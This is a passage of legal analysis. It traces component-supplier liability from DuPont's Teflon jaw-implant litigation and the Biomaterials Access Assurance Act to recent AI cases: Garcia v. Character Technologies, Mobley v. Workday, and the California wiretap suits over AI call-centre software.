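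In March 1967 DuPont wrote to the hospital that it did not make Teflon for medical use and had not done the long-term studies such a use required. It also cited published reports that pure Teflon implants wore badly and tended to disintegrate in load-bearing joints. DuPont made the hospital sign a disclaimer before it would sell the material. Homsy replied that he knew the reports, that DuPont's account of them was "crucially incomplete", and that later research had solved the problem. In 1977 DuPont had him sign a second statement, under which Vitek took full responsibility for any medical use and agreed to follow the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

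For some years Homsy seemed to be right. Two FDA advisory committees concluded that long-term trials had shown that Proplast was safe and effective, and in 1983 the agency authorised the sale of the jaw implants. By the late 1980s, however, it was clear that the film was wearing down into particles. Patients said the failed implants ground away the surrounding bone and left them in pain. DuPont stopped supplying Vitek in November 1989, Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, and the FDA ordered the implants off the market in January 1991.

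Patients who could no longer collect much from Vitek sued DuPont. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) counts 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years.

Estimates of DuPont's legal costs differ widely. Galasso and Luo put them at over $40 million, or about $61,000 a lawsuit. The House Judiciary Committee's report on the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act* (1998), relying on a letter from a DuPont lawyer, put them at "several million dollars". The committee also thought that DuPont had sold less than $100 of Teflon for the implants, while Galasso and Luo's figure is a few thousand dollars. On any combination of these figures, DuPont spent at least hundreds of times what it earned from the sales on its defence.

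### Why the court sided with DuPont

Federal judges sent about 280 of the cases to a single court in Minnesota. That court granted DuPont summary judgment, ruling without a trial because the undisputed facts were enough to decide the cases. The patients appealed to the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, arguing that the film was defectively designed for a use DuPont could foresee and that DuPont should have warned patients and their doctors directly.

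Bowman rejected both arguments in October 1996. The film itself was not defective, and it had many safe industrial uses, from pipe insulation to solar collectors. Vitek had chosen an unsuitable material, so the defect lay in the implant's design. Bowman quoted another appeals court, which had said that if DuPont had designed Teflon differently, "it would not have been Teflon". He also held that DuPont's ability to foresee the danger was irrelevant, because otherwise a supplier would need an expert in every customer's line of business, and a company that sells screws would have to study every machine that might contain one.

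DuPont, however, had itself described this danger in 1967, so it did not need to hire an expert to learn about it. Judge Heaney, dissenting in the same case, would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew and whether it should have refused to sell Teflon for implants or given Vitek better warnings. He cited a chemist who had worked at DuPont for over thirty years and testified that any Teflon will fragment severely under constant pressure from sharp edges. Heaney thought a supplier should not escape liability if it knows how the buyer will use its product and knows that the use is dangerous whatever the design.

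Heaney's principle is sound, but it fits these facts imperfectly. DuPont had already warned Vitek's founder, who had read the same studies and disagreed with DuPont about them, so the stronger claim was that DuPont should have stopped supplying Vitek much earlier. That would have required a plastics company to overrule an implant specialist, and later the FDA. A jury might still have blamed DuPont for continuing to sell after the first reports of disintegrating implants, and Heaney's approach would have let the patients try to prove that claim.

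His view did not prevail. Other federal appeals courts had already ruled for DuPont in similar cases, and Bowman noted in a later opinion that DuPont and Dow Chemical had "enjoyed consistent success" against jaw-implant patients.

### The component-parts rule

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, set out the rule in section 5 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A component supplier is liable for harm from a finished product in two situations. Either the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or the supplier substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

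If DuPont had shipped contaminated film and the contamination had injured patients, it would have been liable for a defective component. If its engineers had helped Vitek decide how thick the film should be in a jaw, it could have been liable for taking part in integrating it into the implant. Neither ground for liability covers selling ordinary film to a company that then designed an implant. Bowman also mentioned an exception in earlier case law for parts the supplier had specially designed for a particular use.

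The California Supreme Court summarised the drafters' comments in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). In the drafters' view, it is fair to hold suppliers responsible for defects in their own goods, but suppliers cannot reasonably follow the development of every product that might contain those goods. If an expert buyer picks a component that is unsuited to its special purpose, the supplier need not warn the buyer or the public of the mismatch. A basic raw material such as sand or kerosene cannot be defectively designed. A duty to warn would force its supplier to investigate manufacturers "over whom the supplier has no control".

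This last phrase limits how far the reasoning extends. It assumes a supplier that loses sight of its goods once they leave the warehouse.

### Bulk suppliers and expert buyers

Two related defences often come up alongside the component-parts rule, and the California court admits that the terminology is "notoriously confusing". The bulk-supplier defence applies the component-parts rule to raw materials sold in bulk for further processing. The expert-buyer defence, which California calls the sophisticated intermediary doctrine, is for suppliers of hazardous materials, who have a duty to warn the people who eventually come into contact with the material but can sometimes leave the warning to the buyer.

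The trial judge in the Teflon litigation also ruled for DuPont on an expert-buyer defence, because DuPont had made sure that Vitek understood the risks. Bowman did not need to decide that point. *Webb* shows how the defence can fail.

William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, handled dusty asbestos-cement pipe made by Johns-Manville between 1969 and 1979 and later developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, to Johns-Manville without ever taking possession of the material. Johns-Manville was the country's largest maker of asbestos products, had its own research department and had known of the health hazards since the 1930s. The jury still assigned 18 percent of the fault to Special Electric, 49 percent to Johns-Manville and the rest to others. The trial judge set aside the verdict against Special Electric,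 reasoning that the company had no need to warn such a knowledgeable buyer.

The California Supreme Court restored the verdict. A supplier can use this defence if it gave the buyer adequate warnings, or the buyer was expert enough not to need them, and it reasonably relied on the buyer to warn people further down the chain. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how dangerous the material is, how likely the buyer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could feasibly warn people itself. According to HarrisMartin's *Calif. Supreme Court Adopts Sophisticated Intermediary Doctrine*, Special Electric had not shown that it "actually and reasonably" relied on Johns-Manville. The record contained little evidence of such care, and one of Special Electric's brokers had even claimed that crocidolite was "safer" than other asbestos.

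A month later the same court decided *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016). Flavio Ramos, a metal foundry worker, developed a lung disease that he blamed on fumes and dust from materials several suppliers had sold to the foundry. The suppliers invoked the component-parts rule. Lewis Brisbois' *Daily Blast June 23, 2016* (2016) reports that the court held the rule does not protect a supplier when its material has not become part of a different finished product and injures someone while being used as the supplier intended. The law firm Severson & Werson explains that a supplier can accurately predict how a factory will use its product, so the usual reason for protecting the supplier does not apply.

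In *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered the reverse situation, in which the supplier's own product was harmless until someone else added a dangerous part. Manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos insulation or parts to work. Some of the equipment arrived without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two sailors who had worked around this equipment developed cancer. The asbestos makers were largely bankrupt, so the sailors' families sued the equipment makers.

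The manufacturers wanted a rule that they never have to warn about parts they did not supply, while the lower appeals court had required a warning whenever the later addition was foreseeable. The Supreme Court rejected both rules. Under its test, a manufacturer must warn if its product requires the added part, if it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and if it has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. Three justices dissented because they thought each company should answer only for its own product. The decision governs maritime cases, and state courts need not follow it. Still, it gives weight to the supplier's knowledge, which Bowman had set aside, without making the supplier responsible for every part a customer might foreseeably add.

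### The suppliers leave

DuPont had changed its policy by the time Bowman ruled in its favour. In January 1993 it told customers that it could no longer justify unrestricted sales, given the "unpredictable and excessive costs" of dealing with implant makers. It would phase out sales for permanent implants within about a year and sell for temporary implants only under special contracts. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning had stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, after a similar wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants.

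Galasso and Luo cite an industry survey in which about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of the others would sell only if the customer promised to cover their legal losses and could prove it had the insurance or assets to do so. Suppliers lost little revenue by leaving the market. By one estimate, polymer sales to implant makers brought in only 0.005 percent as much as sales to other industries.

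Some people doubted there was a shortage. The survey came from a report commissioned by the device makers' trade association. Five Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee pointed out in 1998 that an industry register still listed several manufacturers for almost every implant supposedly in danger. They relied on work by a consumer group that opposed the industry's bill. Their evidence was also incomplete, because a register of finished devices does not show whether manufacturers were using stockpiled materials or had delayed work on new products. They also claimed that plaintiffs rarely sued material suppliers, which is hard to reconcile with the 651 lawsuits mentioned in the same report.

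### The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act

Congress sided with the industry in the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. Under the Act, a company that supplies materials or parts for an implant is not liable for harm the implant causes unless it also made the implant, sold it, or delivered goods that failed to meet the agreed specifications. A supplier can also be treated as the implant's maker if it is under common ownership with the manufacturer and the manufacturer could not pay a likely judgment.

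The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act closely follows what most courts were already doing, so its main change was procedural. A supplier can ask for dismissal at the start of the case, and the judge decides based on the written pleadings and sworn statements. Until the judge rules, the patient generally cannot demand the supplier's documents, and those demands are the expensive stage of an American lawsuit. In his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) said the law was necessary because suppliers feared the cost of defending themselves, even though they had never been found liable.

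According to its preamble, the Act does not protect negligent suppliers. After a final judgment against the manufacturer, the patient has 90 days to ask the court to bring the supplier back into the case. To allow this, the judge must find that the supplier's negligence or deliberate wrongdoing caused the harm, and that the patient is unlikely to recover the full damages from the remaining defendants.

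The dissenting Democrats doubted that this would help many people, since a patient must find evidence against the supplier without access to the supplier's files. The procedure also depends on a final judgment against the manufacturer, and a case against a bankrupt manufacturer may never reach one. Patients in the position of Vitek's could then be unable to pursue the supplier when they most need to. The committee's majority accepted this kind of outcome, arguing that one company's bankruptcy does not create a duty for another.

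Congress also excluded claims over silicone gel in breast implants from the law, but said this implied nothing about whether silicone was harmful. Suppliers rarely used the law. Galasso and Luo cite a 2016 article that found courts had tested it five times, and the supplier had won each time.

### What the lawsuits did to implant research

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier would leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose a material costs nothing to make, and its value to different device makers is spread evenly between $0 and $1 a unit. With no risk of lawsuits, the supplier earns most by charging 50 cents, and half of the device makers buy. If each unit also brings an expected legal cost of *l* dollars, the most profitable price rises to (1 + *l*)/2 and the share of device makers who buy falls to (1 − *l*)/2. At an expected cost of 50 cents, the price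 is 75 cents and a quarter of them buy. Once the expected cost reaches $1, the supplier cannot profit at any price and leaves the market. The legal cost includes lawyers' fees and managers' time as well as damages, so a supplier that expects to win every case may still leave.

To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo counted patent applications for medical devices from 1985 to 1995 in 2,696 narrow technical categories. They identified implant patents with a text-searching program and classified a category as implants if at least 80 percent of its patents were for implants. They used the other categories as the comparison group, and left out jaw and breast implants because the failures themselves might have discouraged inventors there. They then compared how patenting changed in each group after Vitek's bankruptcy in 1990, a method called difference-in-differences.

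From 1990 on, the average category in the comparison group had 2.06 patents a year. Implant categories had averaged 0.52 fewer than that group before 1990, so they would have had about 1.54 a year if the gap had stayed the same. They fell short of that by 0.56, or 36 percent.

The effect is large, and several further tests support it. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990. Patenting in implant categories fell among firms of every size, though least among the six largest. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants fell by about half in Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate, although the estimate from their full set of devices was less certain. While the lawsuits targeted suppliers, the loss of innovation came among their customers, and polymer research did not suffer noticeably, even at DuPont.

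Implant patenting fell more among American firms than among foreign ones, by 0.34 patents a year per category, and this comparison is probably the most informative test. Foreign device makers faced the same American product liability law when they sold in the United States, and presumably the same nervous patients, but they could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. The difference makes it less likely that the decline came only from weaker demand or from device makers' own fear of being sued.

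The timing fits less well. The decline began in 1990, two years before Dow left the market and three years before DuPont's letter. In 1990 it was only about a quarter as large as in 1995, as one would expect if supplies gradually shrank, but the early part must have had another cause. Inventors may have seen the shortage coming, and they may also have worried about their own liability.

The 36 percent figure measures how far implant patents fell short of the trend for other devices, not how far they fell from their earlier level. Some of the shortfall may reflect companies moving research from implants to other devices, which would raise patenting in the comparison group, but Galasso and Luo estimate that this explains at most 17 percent of the effect. Patent counts also do not measure how many patients went without a device that would have helped them. Galasso and Luo put the lost benefits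 at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure does not fully allow for the injuries that fewer or safer implants might have prevented, such as those from the Proplast jaw implant, which would have counted as an innovation in 1983.

Implant patenting by American firms recovered four or five years after the 1998 Act. The Act may have helped, but by then device makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better insurance. Galasso and Luo say they cannot separate these causes. They saw no later surge to make up for the missing patents, which suggests that the research was lost rather than postponed. The version they published in 2022 keeps the main conclusion that liability risk for suppliers can have a significant chilling effect on their customers' innovation.

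Two earlier studies of large samples, one by Galasso and Luo, found that greater liability risk was on average associated with more research or more patenting, partly because companies invest in safer products. The implant case therefore doesn't show that liability generally discourages invention. It combined large suppliers that had plenty of other customers, small buyers that were likely to go bankrupt, and risks that nobody could price well enough to insure or divide by contract. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could meet the same conditions.

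### Is a foundation model like Teflon?

A foundation model resembles Teflon film because it has many harmless uses, and its maker cannot become an expert in all of them. If a hospital builds a diagnostic tool on a model whose provider has warned that it is unsuitable for medicine, the provider's position is close to DuPont's. But Teflon film is chemically inert. It was in Vitek's implant exactly as DuPont had made it, and only the implant's design determined what happened to it. A voice model, by contrast, composes each sentence during the call, turning the debt collector's instructions into threats that respond to whatever the frightened woman says.

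A model can also be defective itself. If an honest debt collector's calling agent invents an arrest warrant, the mistake comes from the component, and section 5 does not protect the maker of a defective component. The provider might answer that every language model sometimes makes things up, just as all Teflon wears under pressure, so the collector chose an unsuitable material. That argument is weaker for software, because DuPont could not change how Teflon wears without making a different substance, while a provider can retrain a model to invent fewer facts and sell it under the same name. A rival model that made the mistake less often would be good evidence that a better design was possible.

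The comparison with Teflon fits some dangers better. A voice convincing enough to comfort a lonely caller can also impersonate a police officer, and making it less convincing would spoil the product. It is much easier to make the product refuse to claim to be a police officer without losing anything useful.

Courts protected DuPont largely because Vitek was better placed to judge the danger. The provider of a foundation model often knows more than its customers about how the model fails, and may have tested how readily it will impersonate officials. A provider that sells hosted access may also be able to see how customers use the model, whereas DuPont learned about the implants because a customer told it. The Restatement's argument about manufacturers that a supplier can't control is weaker when the supplier can quickly suspend a customer's account, but it applies fully to an open-weight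 model running on someone else's computers.

The amount of help a provider gives is likely to matter too. A provider whose engineer adjusts a model for one customer's product comes close to substantial participation in the product's design, which is roughly what plaintiffs allege about Google's part in another company's chatbot. Other customers add so little to a model that it is doubtful they have built a new product. *Ramos* could then count against the provider, because the person harmed encountered the provider's own product in ordinary use. European product liability rules avoid part of this argument by making component makers liable for defective components, including software.

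The economic comparison is also uncertain. DuPont could stop supplying implant makers with little financial loss, but selling to deployers is a large part of a model provider's business, so a provider is unlikely to leave the market altogether. It could easily drop a small, risky group of customers, such as debt collectors or medical device makers, and the honest firms in that group would lose access too.

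None of these cases involved a buyer like the debt collector. Homsy believed in his implant, so a supplier could reasonably warn him and trust him to act on the warning. A supplier cannot reasonably rely on a fraudster to warn his victims, however well he understands the product. If the provider knew nothing about the calls, the woman would probably lose under both Bowman's approach and Heaney's. If it had read the complaints and kept the account open, Heaney would have sent her case to a jury. Under Bowman's opinion, the provider could still argue that its model was a sound component in somebody else's harmful product.

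## Google and Workday sued over a customer's product or decision

In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied the component-parts rule, which had protected DuPont, to a chatbot app. Google, the alleged component supplier, failed to get the case dismissed, although another company had designed, named and released the app. A judge in California had already allowed Derek Mobley, the rejected job applicant, to sue Workday over hiring decisions that formally belonged to its customers.

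### Google's part in Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people chat with artificial characters, many based on fictional ones. Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, left his school basketball team and spent more and more time alone in his room. He died by suicide in February 2024. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its two founders and Google.

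The defendants asked for dismissal before the evidence was tested, so Judge Anne Conway took Garcia's account as true. On that account, the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, were engineers at Google when they developed LaMDA, a language model trained for open-ended conversation. They wanted to release it to the public in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google employees also worried that people would read too much meaning into text from a machine. Google still encouraged Shazeer and De Freitas to stay and keep developing the technology. They began work on their startup while still at Google, left in November 2021 and released Character.AI about a year later.

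In May 2023 Google agreed to supply Character Technologies with cloud computing, including specialised processors for running its model. Google received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024, about five months after Sewell's death, the startup announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model, and Google rehired the founders. Garcia alleged that the founders had set up the company to avoid Google's safety procedures and protect Google's brand, then returned to Google and left a shell company behind.

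Google replied that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that the complaint identified no proprietary Google part in it. Google described itself as an investor and service provider.

### Published technology and a supplied part

Garcia could bring a product liability claim only if the app was a product. Conway held that it was a product for claims about its design, such as the characters' human mannerisms or the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

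Google could then be liable on either ground of the component-parts rule, for supplying a defective component or for substantially participating in integrating it into the product. But Conway agreed with Google that it had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that Character.AI used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. Conway relied on an earlier case in which generic drug manufacturers had used the same label as other pharmaceutical companies. Those companies had not supplied a component to the manufacturers that copied them. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that publishes a method for training chatbots has not supplied a component to firms that use the method to train their own.

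Beyond copying, Garcia alleged that the model underlying Character.AI had been invented and first built at Google, and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. She made part of this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts that a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove. If the allegation was true, Google had supplied its own work to this particular company.

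Conway relied mainly on the cloud contract to show that Google had also participated in integrating the model. Garcia alleged that the app "wouldn't be a product" without Google's processors. Conway contrasted this with a case in which a supplier had designed car seats together with the car company Saturn. That court found no substantial participation, because most components have to be designed to work in a finished product.

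This comparison seems to favour Google. A company that helps to design a car's seats has more influence over how the car protects its passengers than a company that rents out processors has over how a chatbot talks to teenagers. The dates also count against Garcia. Character.AI had been public for months before May 2023, and Sewell had downloaded it in April, so the app existed before the partnership that had supposedly made it possible. Further evidence might have helped her case, for example if it showed that Google had supplied computing power earlier or that its engineers had advised on the model's behaviour. Conway did not need that evidence yet, because Garcia's allegations only had to be plausible.

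Garcia alleged that the model's humanlike manner was a defect, that it led Sewell to believe in the characters, and that this caused his death. Google's employees had worried about something similar in 2021, which made the alleged defect important to her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies.

### What Google knew

To claim aiding and abetting, Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrong and substantially assisted it. Failing to know through carelessness is not enough. Conway cited cases in which banks ignored warning signs on a fraudster's account but were not liable, because the signs showed only that the banks should have known.

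A plaintiff can prove knowledge indirectly, though. In *Perlman v. Wells Fargo*, the bank's own fraud investigator had quickly found unusual activity in the accounts of a man running a Ponzi scheme. A federal appeals court thought this could support an inference that the bank knew about the fraud. Garcia alleged that Google's internal reports had revealed dangers in LaMDA and that Character Technologies had built its app on LaMDA. Conway applied the same reasoning and found it plausible that Google actually knew the company was distributing a defective product.

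The inference against Google is weaker than the one against Wells Fargo, because the bank had investigated the accounts used in the fraud, while Google's employees had studied Google's own model before the app existed. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed out that Conway could not consider what either company had done about the problem since 2021. If Google believed that either company had dealt with it, Google lacked the knowledge that Garcia attributed to it.

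Google also argued that aiding and abetting cannot apply to strict product liability, because a manufacturer can be strictly liable without knowing about a defect. Conway answered in a footnote that the manufacturer's ignorance may not matter to its own liability, but a plaintiff can still try to prove that the helper knew.

The other dispute was whether Google's services counted as assistance. Routine business services usually don't, and Google could point to *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided terrorists who used their platforms. Conway distinguished that case because the terrorists had used services open to everyone, whereas Google had allegedly offered its cloud services only to highly sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs. She also noted that Garcia had stressed how much help Google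 gave, how long it lasted and how close the two companies were.

Under this reasoning, an AI company would look more like Twitter if it opened accounts for anyone with a credit card, and more like Google if it assigned engineers to a major customer. But large customers often negotiate special terms for cloud services. If tailoring alone made assistance substantial, the test would partly measure the customer's size rather than the supplier's involvement in the wrongdoing. Liability therefore has to depend largely on what the supplier knew.

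Conway also allowed a negligence claim, but said less there about Google's separate position. She reasoned that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing Character.AI to the public and could control that risk. Google argued that it had not released the app, and in discussing duty, Conway did not explain why Google in particular could have controlled the risk.

### Would the same reasoning cover every model provider?

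Goldman called the ruling "extremely dangerous" for the AI industry. He thought the component claim suggested that anyone who makes a language model available for another firm's product could be strictly liable for any resulting harm. Model makers would then offer only their own products, and fewer firms would be able to build on or customise their models. He admitted that he did not know enough about product liability to judge how new the reasoning was.

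The rule that Conway applied requires a defect that caused the injury, so "any harm" overstates it. If a customer uses a sound model for fraud, the resulting harm does not make the model defective. The aiding-and-abetting claim was even narrower because it relied on a history that few model providers share. Google had allegedly employed the app's inventors, refused to release their earlier model because of safety concerns, and then helped their new company run a model based on it.

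But these limits protect an ordinary provider less than they might seem to. A company that sells access to its model through an API could not argue, as Google did, that the customer had merely used similar published technology. If the model is defective, the component claim does not require that the provider gave tailored help or knew of the danger. The provider's liability then depends largely on what a court counts as a defect.

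Garcia identified the model's humanlike character as the defect, and nearly all conversational models are humanlike to some degree. If courts accepted that trait as a defect in the model itself, Goldman's concern would be justified for many chatbots. Courts might instead look at what the deployer added. Character Technologies allegedly offered characters that insisted they were real people, and the app's rating allowed children as young as 12. Another company could build a homework assistant with the same model without making either choice. Evidence about which company was responsible for how the characters talked could have decided the component claim, but the case did not reach that question.

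The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before Garcia had to prove her allegations or Google its denials. Plaintiffs can cite Conway's order, but it is one trial judge's ruling on an untested complaint, and other judges need not follow it. If Character Technologies had been unable to pay, Garcia would have had more reason to pursue Google, but Google would have been no more responsible.

The woman whom the debt collector frightened would need different evidence of knowledge from Garcia's. The research at Google mattered because the alleged wrong was distributing a product with the trait that employees had described. The voice model provider's tests may have shown that the model could impersonate police officers, but that would not prove the provider knew one customer was using it to do so. For the woman, the closest equivalent to the evidence in *Perlman* would be a record that the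 provider's abuse team had investigated the collector's account and found the calls.

### Workday as the employers' agent

Mobley's lawsuit does not depend on whether software is a product. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, alleged that he had applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 with companies that used Workday's screening tools and had been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements allegedly matched those of the contract position he already held there.

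Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this only makes employers responsible for their agents. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument and read the definition as forbidding the agents themselves to discriminate. Several federal appeals courts had taken a similar view where an employer handed over a traditional function, such as hiring, to another company.

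In one of those cases, a company that administered retirement benefits used mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. The court had asked what responsibility the employer delegated, not how the administrator did the calculation. Lin thought Workday's argument would let such an administrator escape liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculation. She saw nothing in the law to justify treating software and human decision-makers so differently.

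At the hearing she asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its software to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination would fail against employers who did not know what the software was doing. Unless the vendor counts as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor intended to discriminate.

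Workday's strongest precedent was a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under these laws. That court reasoned that supervisors have limited resources and that employers already control them closely. Lin found neither reason persuasive for a separate technology company. Mobley had not alleged that employers tightly controlled Workday and its algorithms, so making Workday liable would do more than duplicate the employers' liability.

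She did not extend this to all software used in hiring. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, neither the spreadsheet's maker nor the email provider that delivers the rejection letters becomes the employer's agent. Workday's software was different because it allegedly recommended some applicants and rejected others, and did more than apply the employer's criteria "in a rote way".

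Lin allowed Mobley's claim of disparate impact to proceed. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Mobley's many applications helped his claim, because a single rejection would have been weak evidence about the software, but Workday was the common factor in more than 100. An individual employer would not necessarily have seen the pattern in its own records. A central supplier can therefore be easier to sue than its customers, although Mobley would still have to prove that the software caused the pattern by disadvantaging people in a protected group.

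But Lin dismissed his allegation that Workday was an employment agency, because he had found the jobs himself and Workday had only screened him. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because awareness of a discriminatory effect does not establish an intention to produce it.

Mobley also accused Workday of aiding and abetting discrimination under California law. Lin dismissed this claim because he had not identified an employer that discriminated against him or explained how Workday knew about the discrimination, but allowed him to try again. The agency claim avoided both problems because it concerned Workday's own conduct, so Mobley did not have to show that Workday had knowingly helped a customer discriminate.

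### A nationwide age claim

In May 2025, Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025) let the age-discrimination claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people in a similar position can choose to join. The proposed collective included everyone aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations". Four other applicants had joined Mobley, and each had submitted hundreds of applications and received almost as many rejections.

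Workday suggested that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, was no reason to withhold notice from the people affected. Her order's only immediate effect was to let the plaintiffs notify them. She applied a standard close to the one for judging whether a complaint is plausible, and Workday could ask her to break up the collective once both sides had gathered more evidence.

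Workday's main factual defence was that it did not recommend applicants. Lin compared this denial with Workday's description of its Candidate Skills Match tool, which uses AI to extract skills from a job advertisement and an application, then rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch the tool off, and Workday maintained that they could ignore its AI features. Lin did not think these options settled the matter, because software can take part in a decision without rejecting anyone automatically.

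This theory is broader than the one the middle-of-the-night rejection emails suggested in 2024. Software that rejects someone before a person sees the application has clearly taken over the first stage of hiring. A rating beside an applicant's name might have a similar effect if recruiters only read applications marked "strong", but it might have none if they interview everyone. Lin thought these differences did not prevent a collective action, because every member was asking whether the same system put older applicants at a disadvantage.

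People had until 7 March 2026 to join the lawsuit, according to *Federal court authorizes notice in lawsuit challenging AI hiring software* (2026), an announcement by the plaintiffs' lawyers at Wiggins Childs. On 6 March, Lin rejected another of Workday's arguments, that the federal age-discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims (HR Dive, 2026). Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had accepted that argument, but Lin's ruling allowed the claim to continue.

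She dismissed some claims under California law. She also dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, who had not explained how the software disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 27 March, alleging that Workday's tools used signs of illness such as gaps in employment and medical leave. Workday denied the allegations and told HR Dive that it did not train its recruiting tools to use or identify race, age or disability. The rulings on agency and certification did not decide whether the tools disadvantaged older applicants.

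### The same legal label with the opposite result

Lin had also called Google an agent of its customer three weeks before her agency ruling in *Mobley*, and that finding had protected Google. *Ambriz v. Google, LLC* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, concerned Google's AI software for call centres. Misael Ambriz called the telephone company Verizon and first spoke to a virtual agent that Google provided. When a human employee took over, Google's software allegedly listened to the conversation, transcribed it and suggested replies.

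Ambriz sued Google under section 631 of the California Invasion of Privacy Act, the wiretapping law also at issue in Eliza Taylor's case against ConverseNow. The section exempts telephone companies and their agents when they act to operate the company's services. Lin reasoned that, by Ambriz's own account, Google was representing Verizon to its customers and acting under Verizon's control. She dismissed his complaint but allowed him to amend it.

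The two rulings are consistent because they apply differently worded statutes. Discrimination law makes an employer's agent liable, while this part of California's wiretapping law exempts a telephone company's agent. The rulings show why a vendor cannot describe itself the same way in every lawsuit. Google benefited from the argument that it acted for Verizon and did what Verizon wanted, but the same argument about employers would have hurt Workday's defence.

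The amended lawsuit described calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot as well as Verizon (Top Class Actions, 2025). An exemption for telephone companies does not obviously apply to a shop or a streaming service. Google argued that it was not an outside listener because its software merely served the businesses that people were calling, but Lin refused to dismiss the lawsuit in February 2025.

Courts in California have used two tests for this defence, as ZwillGen explains in *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025). Under the extension test, a vendor is part of its customer's operation unless it uses the conversations for its own purposes. Under the capability test, the vendor loses the defence if it could use them that way, whether or not it does. Lin chose the capability test because one clause of the statute already requires use of the information,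 and she did not want to read the same requirement into the others.

The plaintiffs could meet that test by pointing to Google's terms, which allowed it to use call data for its own purposes if the business customer gave permission. They did not have to show that Google had trained a model on their calls. Google also argued that its software had done the listening, and that software is not a "person" under the law. ZwillGen reports that Lin quickly rejected this argument because Google is legally a person and had acted through its technology.

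Taylor's case against ConverseNow also used the capability test, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The test's effects may depend on small differences in contracts. Two vendors could transcribe calls with identical software, and only the one whose terms let it use calls to improve its models would count as an outside listener. To avoid this, a provider could promise never to train on customers' calls. It is less clear how the test would apply to a provider that gives up training but still scans calls for fraud. Fraud checks protect callers, but a plaintiff could argue that they serve the provider's own purposes.

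Later complaints have relied more on what vendors publish about themselves. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent run by SoundHound. She argues that SoundHound was not just an extension of the restaurant, and as evidence she quotes its privacy policy, in which the company says it uses conversations to improve its services. She heard a notice that the call would be recorded, but alleges she was not told that another company would receive and use what she said.

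An AI product's ability to access private messages may not be enough on its own to support a federal lawsuit. In July 2026 another case, over Google's use of its Gemini AI in Gmail and other services, failed because the plaintiffs had not shown a concrete injury. They alleged that Gemini could access their private messages but did not identify any personal information that it had actually accessed. They have since amended their complaint. Bleicher and Landis think the Chipotle customer probably avoided federal claims to stay in state court, where the requirements for showing an injury can be less strict.

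In August 2026 the *Ambriz* plaintiffs defended their complaint by arguing that Google could not rely on consent obtained through the policies of the businesses they had called, according to MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026). This is much like the argument over biometric time clocks, where vendors depended on employers to get workers' consent. In September Google filed a reply in support of its motion to dismiss the third amended complaint, claiming that the plaintiffs had made "striking concessions", according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

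### Taking over a function or selling a tool

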